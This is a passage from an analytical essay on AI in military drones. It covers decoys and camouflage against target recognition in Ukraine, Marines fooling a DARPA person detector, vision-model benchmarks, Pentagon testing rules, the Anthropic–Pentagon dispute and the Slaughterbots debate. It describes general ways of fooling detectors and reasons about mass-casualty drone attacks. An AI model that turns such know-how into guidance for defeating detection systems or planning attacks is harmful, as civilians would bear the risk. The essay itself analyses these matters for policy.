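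Both armies use many decoys, including inflatable tanks and fake guns. CSIS lists decoys among the main obstacles for recognition software, but also says the software can detect decoys that fool the human eye. Ukraine's ministry claims that its middle-strike drones can distinguish decoys from real equipment by shape, surface and heat. That may be true of decoys the drones have already encountered, but decoy makers can try to make new ones match real equipment in all three respects.

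Russian crews have also painted vehicles with zebra stripes, apparently to confuse software trained on ordinary camouflage. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's 2025 drone raid on Russian air bases, the Russians gave aircraft different coats of paint and laid tyres on them. These are deliberate covariate shifts, in which the image changes but the correct identification doesn't. The effort suggests that the Russians take the software seriously, but it doesn't show how often the paint works.

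Someone also has to decide what is worth attacking, because a machine that recognises a truck can't determine whether the truck is empty or whether the depot behind it matters more. CSIS found that the software in use was limited to basic recognition and tracking, and that more advanced functions, such as advising operators, were still to come. For attacks deep inside Russia, much of the planning is done before take-off. One operator of the long-range Lyutyi drone usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages from analysts he doesn't know.

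### Who updates the software

Companies do most of the updating. More than 200 in Ukraine make AI drones, according to LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026). They tend to train small models on small image sets, partly because small models run on cheap chips and partly because engineers can retrain them quickly. The images come from the companies' own missions, social media and the defence ministry, which can select relevant footage and let companies train on it in a protected environment. Sorting and labelling the footage is one of the slowest and most expensive parts of the work.

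It is less clear how often the updates arrive. CSIS describes continuous upgrades and frequent retraining to keep up with decoys and camouflage, but it gives a timescale for only one system, Zvook, a network of microphones that detects incoming drones and missiles by their sound. When Russia introduces a new type, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train on, and then updates every sensor remotely. Drone software may take longer to update, since someone has to install the new version on drones already at the front.

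Hardware takes longer to adapt. Fitting one company's recognition kit to a new model of drone takes several weeks to a month. Skydio, an American manufacturer, sent Ukraine drones that used fixed radio frequencies, and Russian jammers defeated them. Its staff made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024 while developing a replacement.

In all of these cases, people adapt the machine. CSIS writes that machine learning lets a system learn from each operation, but for the drones now in use this mostly means that engineers learn from the footage. The Institute for the Study of War wrote that such drones cannot "adapt to battlefield conditions without human intelligence and fine-tuning". The T5 torpedo also needed people to adapt it, but German engineers had to build a new torpedo, while a Ukrainian company can often update its drones by changing a file.

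An organisation can be bad at adapting. The Institute expected Ukraine to benefit from Delta, a military network that pools battlefield data, and thought that the Kremlin's centralised control might hold Russian developers back. If Beskrestnov is right that Russia was ahead 15 months later, those advantages mattered less than they seemed to.

### A worked example

A simple equation shows how guidance, decoys and updates fit together:

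hits = launches × chance of arriving × chance of choosing a real target × chance of striking it

Each chance applies only to drones that got through the previous step. "Arriving" means reaching the target area in working order. All the numbers in this table are illustrative.

| Situation | Launches | Arrives | Chooses a real target | Strikes it | Hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot steers all the way | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 135 |
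| Terminal guidance added | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 360 |
| Enemy puts out decoys | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 180 |
| Engineers retrain the software | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 300 |
| Five months without an update | 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 100 |

Guidance raises the chance of striking from 0.3 to 0.8, which multiplies the hits by 2.7. Decoys then halve the hits. The drones still steer as accurately, but some now hit inflatable tanks. Retraining recovers most of the loss. In the last row, the enemy is assumed to keep changing its decoys and paint, which lowers the chance of choosing a real target by 0.1 for each month without an update. After five months, the guided drones hit less often than the unguided ones did before there were any decoys.

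The example applies best to drones whose software finds or suggests the target. With plain terminal guidance, the pilot chooses the target, so the decoys have to fool a person, who may look more carefully after being fooled once.

The equation also limits where the CSIS estimate can apply. If 70 percent of launches succeed, each of the three chances, including the chance of arriving, must be at least 0.7. That may be realistic for short flights over a thinly defended part of the front, but not against defences like the ones Ukraine reports. In the week from 29 October 2026, Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones and said its forces had stopped 7,225 of them, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya"*. If so, only 9 percent arrived, and even perfect recognition and steering could not have produced more than 722 hits.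 Russia compensated by launching more than 1,100 drones a day.

Faster drones are also more likely to reach their targets. Since late summer Russia has launched thousands of jet-powered attack drones, which are much harder to intercept than the older propeller-driven ones. President Zelensky said in September that Ukraine was stopping about 55 percent of them, and its commander-in-chief said in early December that it was stopping 80 percent or more, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*. By these figures, the share getting through fell from about 45 percent to 20 percent or less in about three months, which would cut the hits per launch by more than half if nothing else changed. Russia also launches decoy drones alongside the real ones to deceive air-defence crews.

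Removing the radio link, as Russia did with the V2U, should make a drone more likely to get through jamming. But without a link the drone can't send back video, so its makers can't see which target it selected or why it missed unless another drone filmed the attack. They therefore lose some of the footage they would need for the next update.

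## Testing against people who try to fool the machine

When Russian crews paint stripes on a vehicle to fool drones, Ukrainian engineers learn whether it works by watching whether the drones miss. Asking friendly soldiers to play the enemy before the weapon reaches the front is cheaper. The soldiers don't need technical training to do this well. In the best-known example, a squad of US Marines fooled a person detector that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing.

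### The Squad X game

DARPA's Squad X programme gave infantry squads robots and sensors to scout for them. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes ground robots and aircraft that carried cameras, radar and electronic surveillance tools and sent their findings to the soldiers' handheld devices. The programme also needed software that could recognise people approaching the squad.

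The defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test of this software in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), drawing on Phil Root, who managed the programme. According to Hauptman's summary, Marines spent six days walking around in front of the machine so that it could learn what people look like. On the seventh day, Root set up a game that any Marine could win by touching the robot before it detected him.

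Eight Marines tried to fool the machine, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling the whole way. One stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he walked.

Root thought people were harder for software to recognize than tanks. A tank looks much the same whether or not it is moving, but a person looks different when standing, walking or carrying a weapon. The detector was trained on people walking, so it had learned which image patterns went with a walking Marine. A somersaulting Marine produced a different pattern, although the right label was still "person". This is a covariate shift, which the Marines created on purpose. A human guard would have become suspicious because boxes and fir trees don't cross open ground by themselves, but the detector could not have learned that from six days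 of people walking.

The Marines had an advantage that most enemies lack. They had produced the training data themselves, so they could guess what it didn't include. Still, they needed only a day to beat the machine.

### How much the game proves

The story is one anecdote, which Root told to Scharre and Scharre retold. It doesn't include how often the detector noticed Marines who walked up without trying to fool it, so the detector may have been poor at detecting people in general. Eight Marines is also a small sample. A detector with a 30 percent chance of noticing each Marine would miss all eight about 6 percent of the time (0.7⁸), and two of these Marines shared a box, so there were fewer than eight separate attempts. Scharre told Hauptman that the result did not represent what AI could do in 2023, and the technology has improved a great deal since then.

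The Marines also weren't under fire. Somersaulting for 300 metres is slow and tiring, and a soldier who tries it in battle may avoid detection by the robot but draw the attention of everyone else.

The importance of a missed detection also depends on the machine's job. The Squad X robots were scouts, and Root said that a human would be involved in any lethal action. If a scout misses an intruder, the squad may still see him. If a sentry gun misses him, it has failed at its job. But a weapon that hunts for people in a town can miss most of the soldiers there and still do terrible harm.

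Suppose such a weapon attacks anyone it recognises as a person, and 50 soldiers and 50 civilians cross its area (all the numbers are invented). It recognises 90 percent of people who walk normally, so it attacks 45 soldiers and 45 civilians. The soldiers then learn a trick that cuts their recognition rate to 10 percent. The weapon now attacks 5 soldiers and 45 civilians, so the civilian share of its victims rises from half to nine-tenths. The trick makes the weapon nearly useless to the army that bought it, but civilians are in as much danger as before because they don't know the trick.

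### Machine vision in 2026

A current general-purpose model would probably recognise a somersaulting Marine, because it was trained on far more than six days of footage. Its weaknesses are harder to predict. Several research groups have looked for them by collecting visual questions that people find easy.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 prompts, some with pictures and some with text only. They chose questions that are simple to explain and solve, where a leading model's failure would be surprising. In one, the model is shown a group of coffee mugs and has to count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with questions about text and symbols.

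The 73 percent is a share of the errors, and the best models made few errors. The top five answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. But when Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, the same five averaged 85.8 percent. Repetition alone would produce much of this drop, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent questions all right only 89 percent of the time. The chance of at least one error likewise grows with each decision a weapon makes in a day.

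The 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compared in detail differed much more in consistency than in peak ability. Every model got at least 98.5 percent of the question families right when one success in four tries was enough. When all four tries had to succeed, scores ranged from 18.6 to 92.4 percent.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 short questions on tasks from reading text to following moving objects, also found that models consistently struggle to see what people see easily. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) examined 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models on tasks that require some intuition about a scene. Errors in perception caused 53 percent of the failures. The two most common mistakes were missing the decisive visual cue and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role. A weapon that makes the second mistake could attack a medic it has identified as a soldier.

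The models in that study also tended to make the same mistakes. On tasks where at least five of them failed, a median of 80 percent failed for the same reason. An army that uses two different models to check each other may therefore get less protection than it expects, and a trick that an enemy finds against one may also work against the other.

Bigger models will probably remove many of these errors. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) fitted curves to the error rates of five series of models and estimated what would remain if model size and image detail both grew without limit. In 72 percent of the perception cases, the remaining error was 1 percent or less, but in 20 percent of them it was at least 20 percent. These figures are extrapolated from averages, and there are individual questions on which the models never improve. A cheap drone also can't use the bigger models, because its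 onboard computer can run only a small one.

None of these studies tested a military detector, and it isn't obvious whether their results overstate or understate how well one would perform. Their questions were designed to expose weak spots, so a detector should do better in ordinary use. But nobody was changing the pictures in response to the models' answers, as an enemy would.

### Why a pass rate flatters the machine

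Suppose engineers test a person detector on trials that resemble its normal use, with these invented results.

| How the person appears | Share of trials | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| In a common way | 90% | 99% |
| In a less common way | 9% | 95% |
| In a way missing from the training data | 1% | 10% |

The pass rate weights each detection rate by how often the case comes up. If *p*(*c*) is the share of trials of kind *c* and *a*(*c*) is the detection rate for that kind, then

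average = Σ *p*(*c*) × *a*(*c*) = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.09 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.98

An opponent who knows about the last row will appear that way every time, and the detector will then find him 10 percent of the time. The relevant figure against him is

worst case = the lowest *a*(*c*) among all the *c* in *C*

where *C* is the set of tricks that he can discover and carry out. The shares *p*(*c*) have dropped out because he chooses the case.

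An opponent must first find a weakness. If each new idea has a 1 in 100 chance of working, he has a 63 percent chance of finding one that works in 100 tries and a 95 percent chance in 300. He can then use it again and teach it to others, so the effort of searching is spread over every later use. Researchers have found the same pattern in superhuman Go programs that lose to opponents who search for their weaknesses.

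More testing of the same kind would only measure the 98 percent figure more precisely. Reading the individual failures would reveal the problem. In 1,000 trials the detector would miss about 22 people, and 9 of those misses would come from the 10 trials in the last row.

A pass rate also gives a manufacturer little reason to fix the problem. If engineers raised the detection rate in the last row from 10 to 90 percent, the average would rise by less than one percentage point. A buyer who compares products by their averages would barely notice the improvement that matters most against an enemy.

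*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations* (Chateigner, 2026) argues that developers can game current evaluations of military AI. It proposes hostile audits with benchmarks kept secret until the test. Secrecy would stop a company from training its product to pass, but the benchmarks would still cover only the tricks the auditor thought of, and an auditor of Squad X might well have left out somersaults. In Root's game, the Marines took one day to expose a problem that six days of data collection had built in. The game worked because Root gave them a goal and let them choose the method.

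The worst case is also hard to test because testers must decide which tricks belong in *C*. Any camera fails if the opponent can stay behind a thick wall, so a test that allowed every possible trick would fail every machine. Testers have to judge which tricks a real enemy could find and would have the resources to use.

### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing that gives "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The requirement covers autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, such as drones with terminal guidance. Testing against a fixed list of countermeasures might satisfy the words "realistic and practicable countermeasures", but an "adaptive" adversary has to be free to try something else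 when the first trick fails.

The directive sets no pass rate, and officials are supposed to establish the minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre noted in a commentary for the think tank CNAS (2023) that the previous version required testing to "ensure" that weapons worked as intended, and he called the new wording softer. The new wording is also more accurate, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will work as intended against an opponent who is free to invent new tactics.

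The directive focuses on "unintended engagements", the Department of Defense's term for attacks on people or things that its commanders and operators did not mean to hit. The term includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The department wants to reduce the risk of such attacks to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job. Its definition of failure rules out a weapon that avoids the risk by never attacking anything.

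Training a weapon to miss fewer real targets can make it mistake more harmless things for targets, so a test has to count both kinds of error. For example, engineers could answer the cardboard-box trick by training the detector to report every moving box, but it would then also report boxes that people were carrying home from a shop.

Much of the directive relies on people to adapt the weapon. Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. Before the weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that engineers can do this fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. If the weapon can't complete an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or get input from its operator. A drone without a radio link can only break off.

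The senior review has gaps. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate chapter on testing. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the review at all, and Just Security points out that some of them could work fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could change that policy quickly. The change would legally call for a new review, and the weapon would also need new tests because results obtained with an operator watching may not hold without one.

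The rules may soon change. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September. In October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* still gave the existing definition as American policy. No revised text seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 wording is apparently still in force.

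A yearly review could help if it brings in new countermeasures sooner, but it could also be used to shorten testing. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what would limit the danger if a revision shortened testing or made it harder for commanders to exercise judgement.

The department may not follow its existing guidance closely. KJZZ reports that in the Government Accountability Office's survey of 10 AI projects, six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, and four said their system's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. But the principles come from a memo and are less binding than the directive, and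 some of the 10 projects were not weapons.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons became a public dispute in early 2026. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a new policy under which AI companies must accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic had already supplied its language model, Claude, to the Pentagon for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but it refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

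Anthropic's chief executive set out the company's position on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk. He did not object to such weapons in principle. He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, and that partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine were vital. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the systems more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

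Amodei said officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use emergency production powers to make it remove the restrictions. Arms Control Today describes what followed in February and March as "unprecedented coercive actions". TechCentral.ie reported that Anthropic repeated its argument about reliability and said it would challenge the penalties in court.

In June a Pentagon official defended the military's use of AI on different grounds, saying that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That statement is about present practice and is compatible with Amodei's claim that the models aren't ready for anything more. But the military's revised targeting doctrine, approved in April, states that the speed of future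 war and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", while acknowledging that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems.

So the two sides agree that full autonomy may become necessary, but disagree about who should decide when a model is ready for it. The Pentagon says a supplier shouldn't make that decision.

Amodei's claim deserves some weight because companies seldom volunteer that their product isn't good enough, and his risked valuable government business to say so. But his statement contains no test results, and it describes the models of February 2026. In the November results of *Humanity's First Exam*, even the best models were inconsistent on easy questions. This fits his view, but answers to questions about coffee mugs can't establish how reliable a weapon would be.

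His claim also covers only frontier models, and the makers of one Russian drone evidently did not wait for those models to become reliable. The drone, which missed its target in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, ran on a small computer that sells from $249, according to Hindustan Times.

### Compared with whom?

People also fall for tricks. U-boat crews believed they had sunk ships when they had not, and armies build inflatable tanks because human pilots and gunners attack them. The Pentagon's directive lists human error first among the things that can make a weapon fail. Anyone who rejects a machine because Marines fooled it should therefore ask how well a human guard would have done.

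The objection is a good one, but we can't settle it from the Squad X game because nobody tested a human guard alongside the robot. An alert guard would surely have noticed a box with someone giggling inside. A guard on his third night without sleep might have missed a man crawling through the grass, while the machine would have worked as well as on the first night. Software can sometimes detect decoys that fool people, as some of the systems in Ukraine reportedly do. The new vision benchmarks do compare models with people, but those people were looking at pictures in safety, which makes human eyesight look better than it would be in combat.

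Amodei also compares autonomous weapons with soldiers, and argues that without proper oversight the weapons can't be relied on for the judgement that professional troops show every day. He gives no error rates for either. A fair test would put soldiers and machines against the same opponents in the same conditions, and count both the civilians each would have shot and the enemies each missed.

Even if guards and detectors had equal error rates, their errors would be distributed differently. A trick that fools one guard in five leaves four who may raise the alarm, but a trick that fools a detector usually fools every copy of it. An enemy who succeeds once can therefore succeed along the whole front until engineers send out an update. The update can repair every copy at once, whereas an army has to retrain its guards one by one. The faster engineers send out updates, the smaller the risk from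 using identical copies.

Harm also depends on the number of encounters. Suppose a soldier and a machine each mistake one civilian in 1,000 for an enemy. If the machine is cheap enough for an army to use it in ten times as many encounters, it will harm ten times as many civilians.

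## The dispute over small killer drones

When a weapon needs no supervision, a few people can use a large number at once. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks this makes small autonomous weapons dangerous even if none of them is clever. He made this argument in a short film, *Slaughterbots*, which he showed to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017.

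### A film for diplomats

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell explains how the film came about. When he addressed the UN talks on autonomous weapons in 2015, campaigners were mostly warning that machines would kill civilians by mistake, such as a child holding a toy gun. He came to think this was the wrong emphasis because it kept both sides arguing about accuracy, while he worried more that someone would use the weapons to kill many people on purpose. He expected them to become "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

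News reports kept illustrating the subject with pictures of the Terminator, which made it look like fiction. Russell responded by making a fictional film, funded by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from AI. The film opens with a sales demonstration of a tiny drone that recognises faces (Crowder, 2017). Unknown attackers then use such drones against politicians and students. The film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018, according to Kallenborn's *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020).

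The Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Within eight years, Russia's V2U drone was selecting its own targets in Ukraine.

### Why autonomy changes the scale

Russell (2016), in *Robots in war*, compared autonomous weapons with rifles. A million Kalashnikovs can kill a lot of people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need a state's support. A few people could acquire and program a million autonomous weapons, so the number of deaths would depend on how many weapons a group had rather than on how many people would fight for it.

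A formula makes the claim easier to examine:

weapons in use at once = the smaller of *W* and *k* × *P*

Here *W* is the number of weapons, *P* is the number of people using them, and *k* is the number of weapons that one person can operate at a time. For a rifle, *k* is 1, so ten people with a thousand rifles can fire only ten at a time. For a drone with terminal guidance, *k* is also about 1, because a pilot still has to find the target. With full autonomy, *k* becomes so large that only *W* limits how many weapons can be used at once.

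A killer drone doesn't have to be very reliable to be effective. Russell points out in his essay that a self-driving car has to avoid mistakes, whereas an army would be satisfied with a weapon that works 80 percent of the time, and could send three if it worried about failures. If the failures are independent, all three will fail only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2³). But a trick that fools one drone will probably fool all three, so Russell's reasoning is strongest when the victims don't know there is anything to evade.

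The formula also leaves out the people who build, buy, move and maintain the weapons, who are still needed when autonomy replaces the pilots. Kallenborn notes in *Swarming Drones* that swarms need a strong industrial base.

### Scharre's four objections

Paul Scharre, the defence analyst who told the story of the Marines and the cardboard box, replied in December 2017. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he said the film works well as propaganda but fails as an argument. He agreed that the technology existed, but said the film's argument also depended on four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence existed, that governments couldn't keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He judged that these assumptions ranged from "questionable,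 at best, to completely fanciful" (quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots*, 2018).

Russell answered in January 2018 with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reprints much of their reply.

On mass production, they pointed out that factories were already making the Switchblade, a small American drone for attacking people, and predicted that an arms race would make such weapons smaller, cheaper and more numerous. An essay in Lawfare also concluded, from a simple estimate, that the film's drones would not be hard to mass-produce. Russia and Ukraine have since deployed millions of drones, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, which shows that governments will build small lethal drones in huge numbers. Most of these drones still need a pilot, however. Scharre was also right that governments build them to fight each other's armies, though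 that may not be much comfort, since a government can order them to be used for something else.

Scharre was most scornful about the claim that nobody could defend against such drones. He said that chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film, and he told Breaking Defense (*Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones*, 2019) that a bigger threat would give people more reason to invest in countermeasures. Russell and his colleagues replied that the British had every reason to stop German bombers during the Blitz, but after 40,000 sorties against their cities, their countermeasures were at most 1.5 percent effective.

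If that means the defenders shot down 1.5 percent of bombers per sortie, the comparison favours the defence more than it seems to. Bombers flew repeatedly, and a 1.5 percent risk per sortie adds up to about 45 percent over 40 sorties. A drone that explodes on arrival makes one trip, so the defence gets one chance. Ukraine does far better than the British did, and by its own count stops about 91 percent of two common types of small Russian drone, but its army needed several years of war to reach that rate. Effective defences do exist, as Scharre said, but most civilians don't live near one. Police in north-west Pakistan, for example, said in 2025 that they lacked the specialised equipment to counter militants' drones, according to Khaama Press' *Pakistan Drone Attacks on Peace Jirga Injure 10 in Bannu*.

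Scharre thought governments could keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists but couldn't stop them from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology was already everywhere. Russell's side expected commercially made drones to become cheaper than an AK-47 and to reach the black market. In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell added that 75 million Kalashnikovs are already in private hands. Kallenborn, who studies swarms and unconventional weapons, was less sure that terrorists could get the more advanced kinds, noting that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about a billion dollars in resources and still failed to make a working biological weapon. Russell replied that no company sells biological weapons, whereas several already sell autonomous ones.

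The use of Turkish Kargu drones in Libya in 2020, an example campaigners often cite, is weaker than it sounds. A World Economic Forum essay (2022) says, citing the UN, that the drones reached non-state actors despite an arms embargo. The forces using them were fighting for Libya's internationally recognised government, so this looks more like a state breaking an embargo than terrorists obtaining a weapon. The UN's report also said the drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, which leaves open whether a person chose the targets.

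The leakage that Scharre conceded has been more common. Militants in Pakistan have used commercially available quadcopters, and Pakistani officials counted at least eight drone attacks in about two and a half months of 2025. On 22 November 2026, two drone attacks on a tribal peace gathering in Bannu injured ten people and killed nobody. No group immediately claimed responsibility.

The remaining dispute is over large coordinated attacks. Russell and his colleagues argued that a state can attack with thousands of tanks or tens of thousands of soldiers, but that a non-state group can match those numbers only with autonomous weapons. Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, accepted part of this. Thirteen homemade drones had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria, and he expected larger attacks, more autonomy and eventually swarms. He did not expect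 the attacks to reach a scale that would justify the term "mass destruction".

So far he has been right. One of the deadliest recorded attacks by a non-state group using drones killed 79 people at a Yemeni military camp in 2020, according to the Lowy Institute's *High-tech drones are changing warfare*. The Houthis carried it out, but they used missiles as well as drones, and they govern much of Yemen. But eight years without a mass attack is only modest evidence about autonomous weapons, because small drones that select their own targets have been in regular use for about two of those years.

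In February 2018 Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed on what was feasible but disagreed about what people would do with it. He traced this disagreement as much to "sociology, politics, and how human institutions react to technology" as to engineering (CNAS, 2018). Events have supported him here too, though not in a way that either side emphasised. Fakti's *Drones Strike UN Facility and Homes in Khartoum* (2026) reports that the UN confirmed that drones killed more than 1,630 civilians from January to October 2026 in Sudan's war between the army and a paramilitary force, out of about 2,230 confirmed civilian casualties. In the first five months, the UN's human rights office documented 33 drone attacks on markets and at least 16 on health facilities, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). Neither account describes the drones as autonomous, and this harm didn't require terrorists, a swarm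 or a machine that could find its own target.

### The lower bar for indiscriminate attack

The film's drones select their targets, which is hard for a machine to do. Choussat (2026) argues in the newsletter *AI Frontiers* that killing civilians indiscriminately, which doesn't require such selection, needs much less autonomy than fighting an army and so will be possible much sooner.

He first explains why soldiers still pilot most drones. A drone working alone on a battlefield would have to cope with decoys, tell its own side from the enemy, anticipate defences and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, and so far only people do all of this well.

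An attacker who accepts any person as a target can skip nearly all of it. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, a post written for the Future of Life Institute, similarly argues that making a weapon effective may be far simpler than making it obey the laws of war, and that this gap may be wider than in any other use of AI.

The obvious objection is that an attacker who doesn't care whom he kills already has cheaper and simpler means. Scharre made this point in 2017 by comparing drones with cars. Much of a drone's advantage is that it can be selective, so an attacker with no preferences gains little from the extra trouble. Choussat's better answer is that a weak state might want drones that could threaten a whole city, in order to deter a stronger enemy.

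But a state that builds drones for deterrence again faces an adaptive opponent, because a deterrent must stay credible for years against an enemy who knows about it and has time to prepare. Kallenborn thinks swarms could be effective mass-casualty weapons but poor deterrents, since there are many possible defences and nuclear weapons are more reliable. So a simple machine is least likely to be enough for deterrence, which is the most plausible reason for a state to build indiscriminate drones.

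Choussat's next premise is that the remaining abilities already exist. Drones can move around inside buildings and follow people, and he thinks the main task left is to combine these abilities in one cheap machine. But combining them takes repeated testing, which is expensive and hard to do in secret. One Ukrainian manufacturer still had trouble with machine vision after almost two years of testing, despite having an army as a customer and a front line nearby. Russell himself told Breaking Defense that a working prototype was already possible and that mass production was the barrier.

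The strength of this objection depends on how reliable the attacker needs the weapon to be. The drone at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station failed at its task and still killed three people. An attacker who only wants to hurt somebody may not wait for the testing that makes a weapon reliable, but one who wants thousands of machines to work on the same day would have to.

The parts are also ordinary consumer goods, and Choussat concludes that governments will find them very difficult to control. Sceptics reply that security services are good at detecting large plots, because every extra member, purchase and test is another chance to be caught. Russell's scaling argument partly answers them, because if autonomy lets fewer people carry out an attack, fewer people have to keep the secret. But autonomy doesn't hide a production line, and Russell thinks inspectors could find one if a treaty gave them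 the power to look. None of these checks restrains a government that builds the weapons openly, or a group it supplies.

Russell's last premise is that nets and interceptors can protect a road or a base but not a whole city, which is too big and has too many people moving about in the open. The reply is that defenders adapt. Russell agrees that a machine with a fixed strategy loses to an opponent who adapts, and compares it to a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock and soon meets someone who always chooses paper. But a city that has never faced such an attack has nothing to adapt to, and what its residents learn from the first one mostly helps the next city attacked. Breaking Defense suggested that the tactic might work only once, like the hijackings of 11 September 2001.

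These objections do more damage to Choussat's claims about scale than to his claim about the threshold.

### Could swarms cause a global catastrophe?

Some researchers have asked whether such weapons could kill on the scale of a pandemic or a nuclear war. In a book chapter written after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke set the threshold at one million deaths across several world regions within a few years at most. They concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach that threshold in the near term.

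Cost was one reason. Aguirre had estimated that small autonomous weapons could eventually be cheap enough to compete with a nuclear strike. Maas and colleagues compared his figures with rough prices for existing weapons of mass destruction. They found that swarms might be less cost-effective, though not dramatically, than most of the options already available to states that wanted to kill on this scale.

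The other reason was production, and it is now much weaker. The chapter cites a 2019 forecast by Jane's, a defence information company, that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. By late October 2026, Russia was launching more than that every two days, counting only two types of drone. Maas and colleagues did write that governments might greatly increase production if they expected to fight an enemy of similar strength, and two governments have since done so.

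Alexey Turchin, who studies extreme risks, thought drone swarms could become a catastrophic risk only if more advanced AI were delayed, drones became extremely cheap, defences lagged behind, and armed forces around the world accepted swarms as a strategic weapon of attack. Even then, he thought swarms were unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

Drones have become cheaper, but these conditions have not been met. Turchin suggested a price below $1 per drone. The small attack drones used in Ukraine cost about $500, which is very cheap for a guided weapon but hundreds of times Turchin's limit. His figure may be too strict, since governments have paid far more for weapons they badly wanted, and Maas and colleagues say it is unclear how far the price would have to fall. But the other conditions don't look much closer to being met. AI has advanced quickly instead of stalling. Defences against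 drones are patchy, but they stop most of those Russia launches. No major power seems to have openly adopted swarms as a weapon for destroying cities.

Drone deaths so far are also far below one million. At the rate the UN has confirmed in Sudan this year, drones would take about 500 years to kill a million civilians. Ukraine gives more reason to worry, because commanders there attribute up to 70 or 80 percent of casualties to drones. But those casualties include the wounded, and causing them took two states, years of fighting and a great many pilots. Drones can clearly make a big war deadlier, but cheaper drones alone wouldn't necessarily let a few people cause one million deaths.

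A government could use autonomous weapons for mass repression or genocide inside its own country, a case that Maas and colleagues mention and that deserves more attention than it has had. The government wouldn't need to hide a factory from the police, and its victims would have little chance to organise a defence. Such a campaign could be a terrible crime without meeting the chapter's definition, which requires deaths in several regions of the world.

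### Are swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Kallenborn would put armed, fully autonomous drone swarms in the same legal and political category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The drones in these swarms coordinate with one another and choose their own targets. He argues that the number of drones can grow until the harm passes any threshold for "mass", and that the drones can't reliably distinguish civilians from soldiers. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he wrote that making this distinction reliably might take near-human AI.

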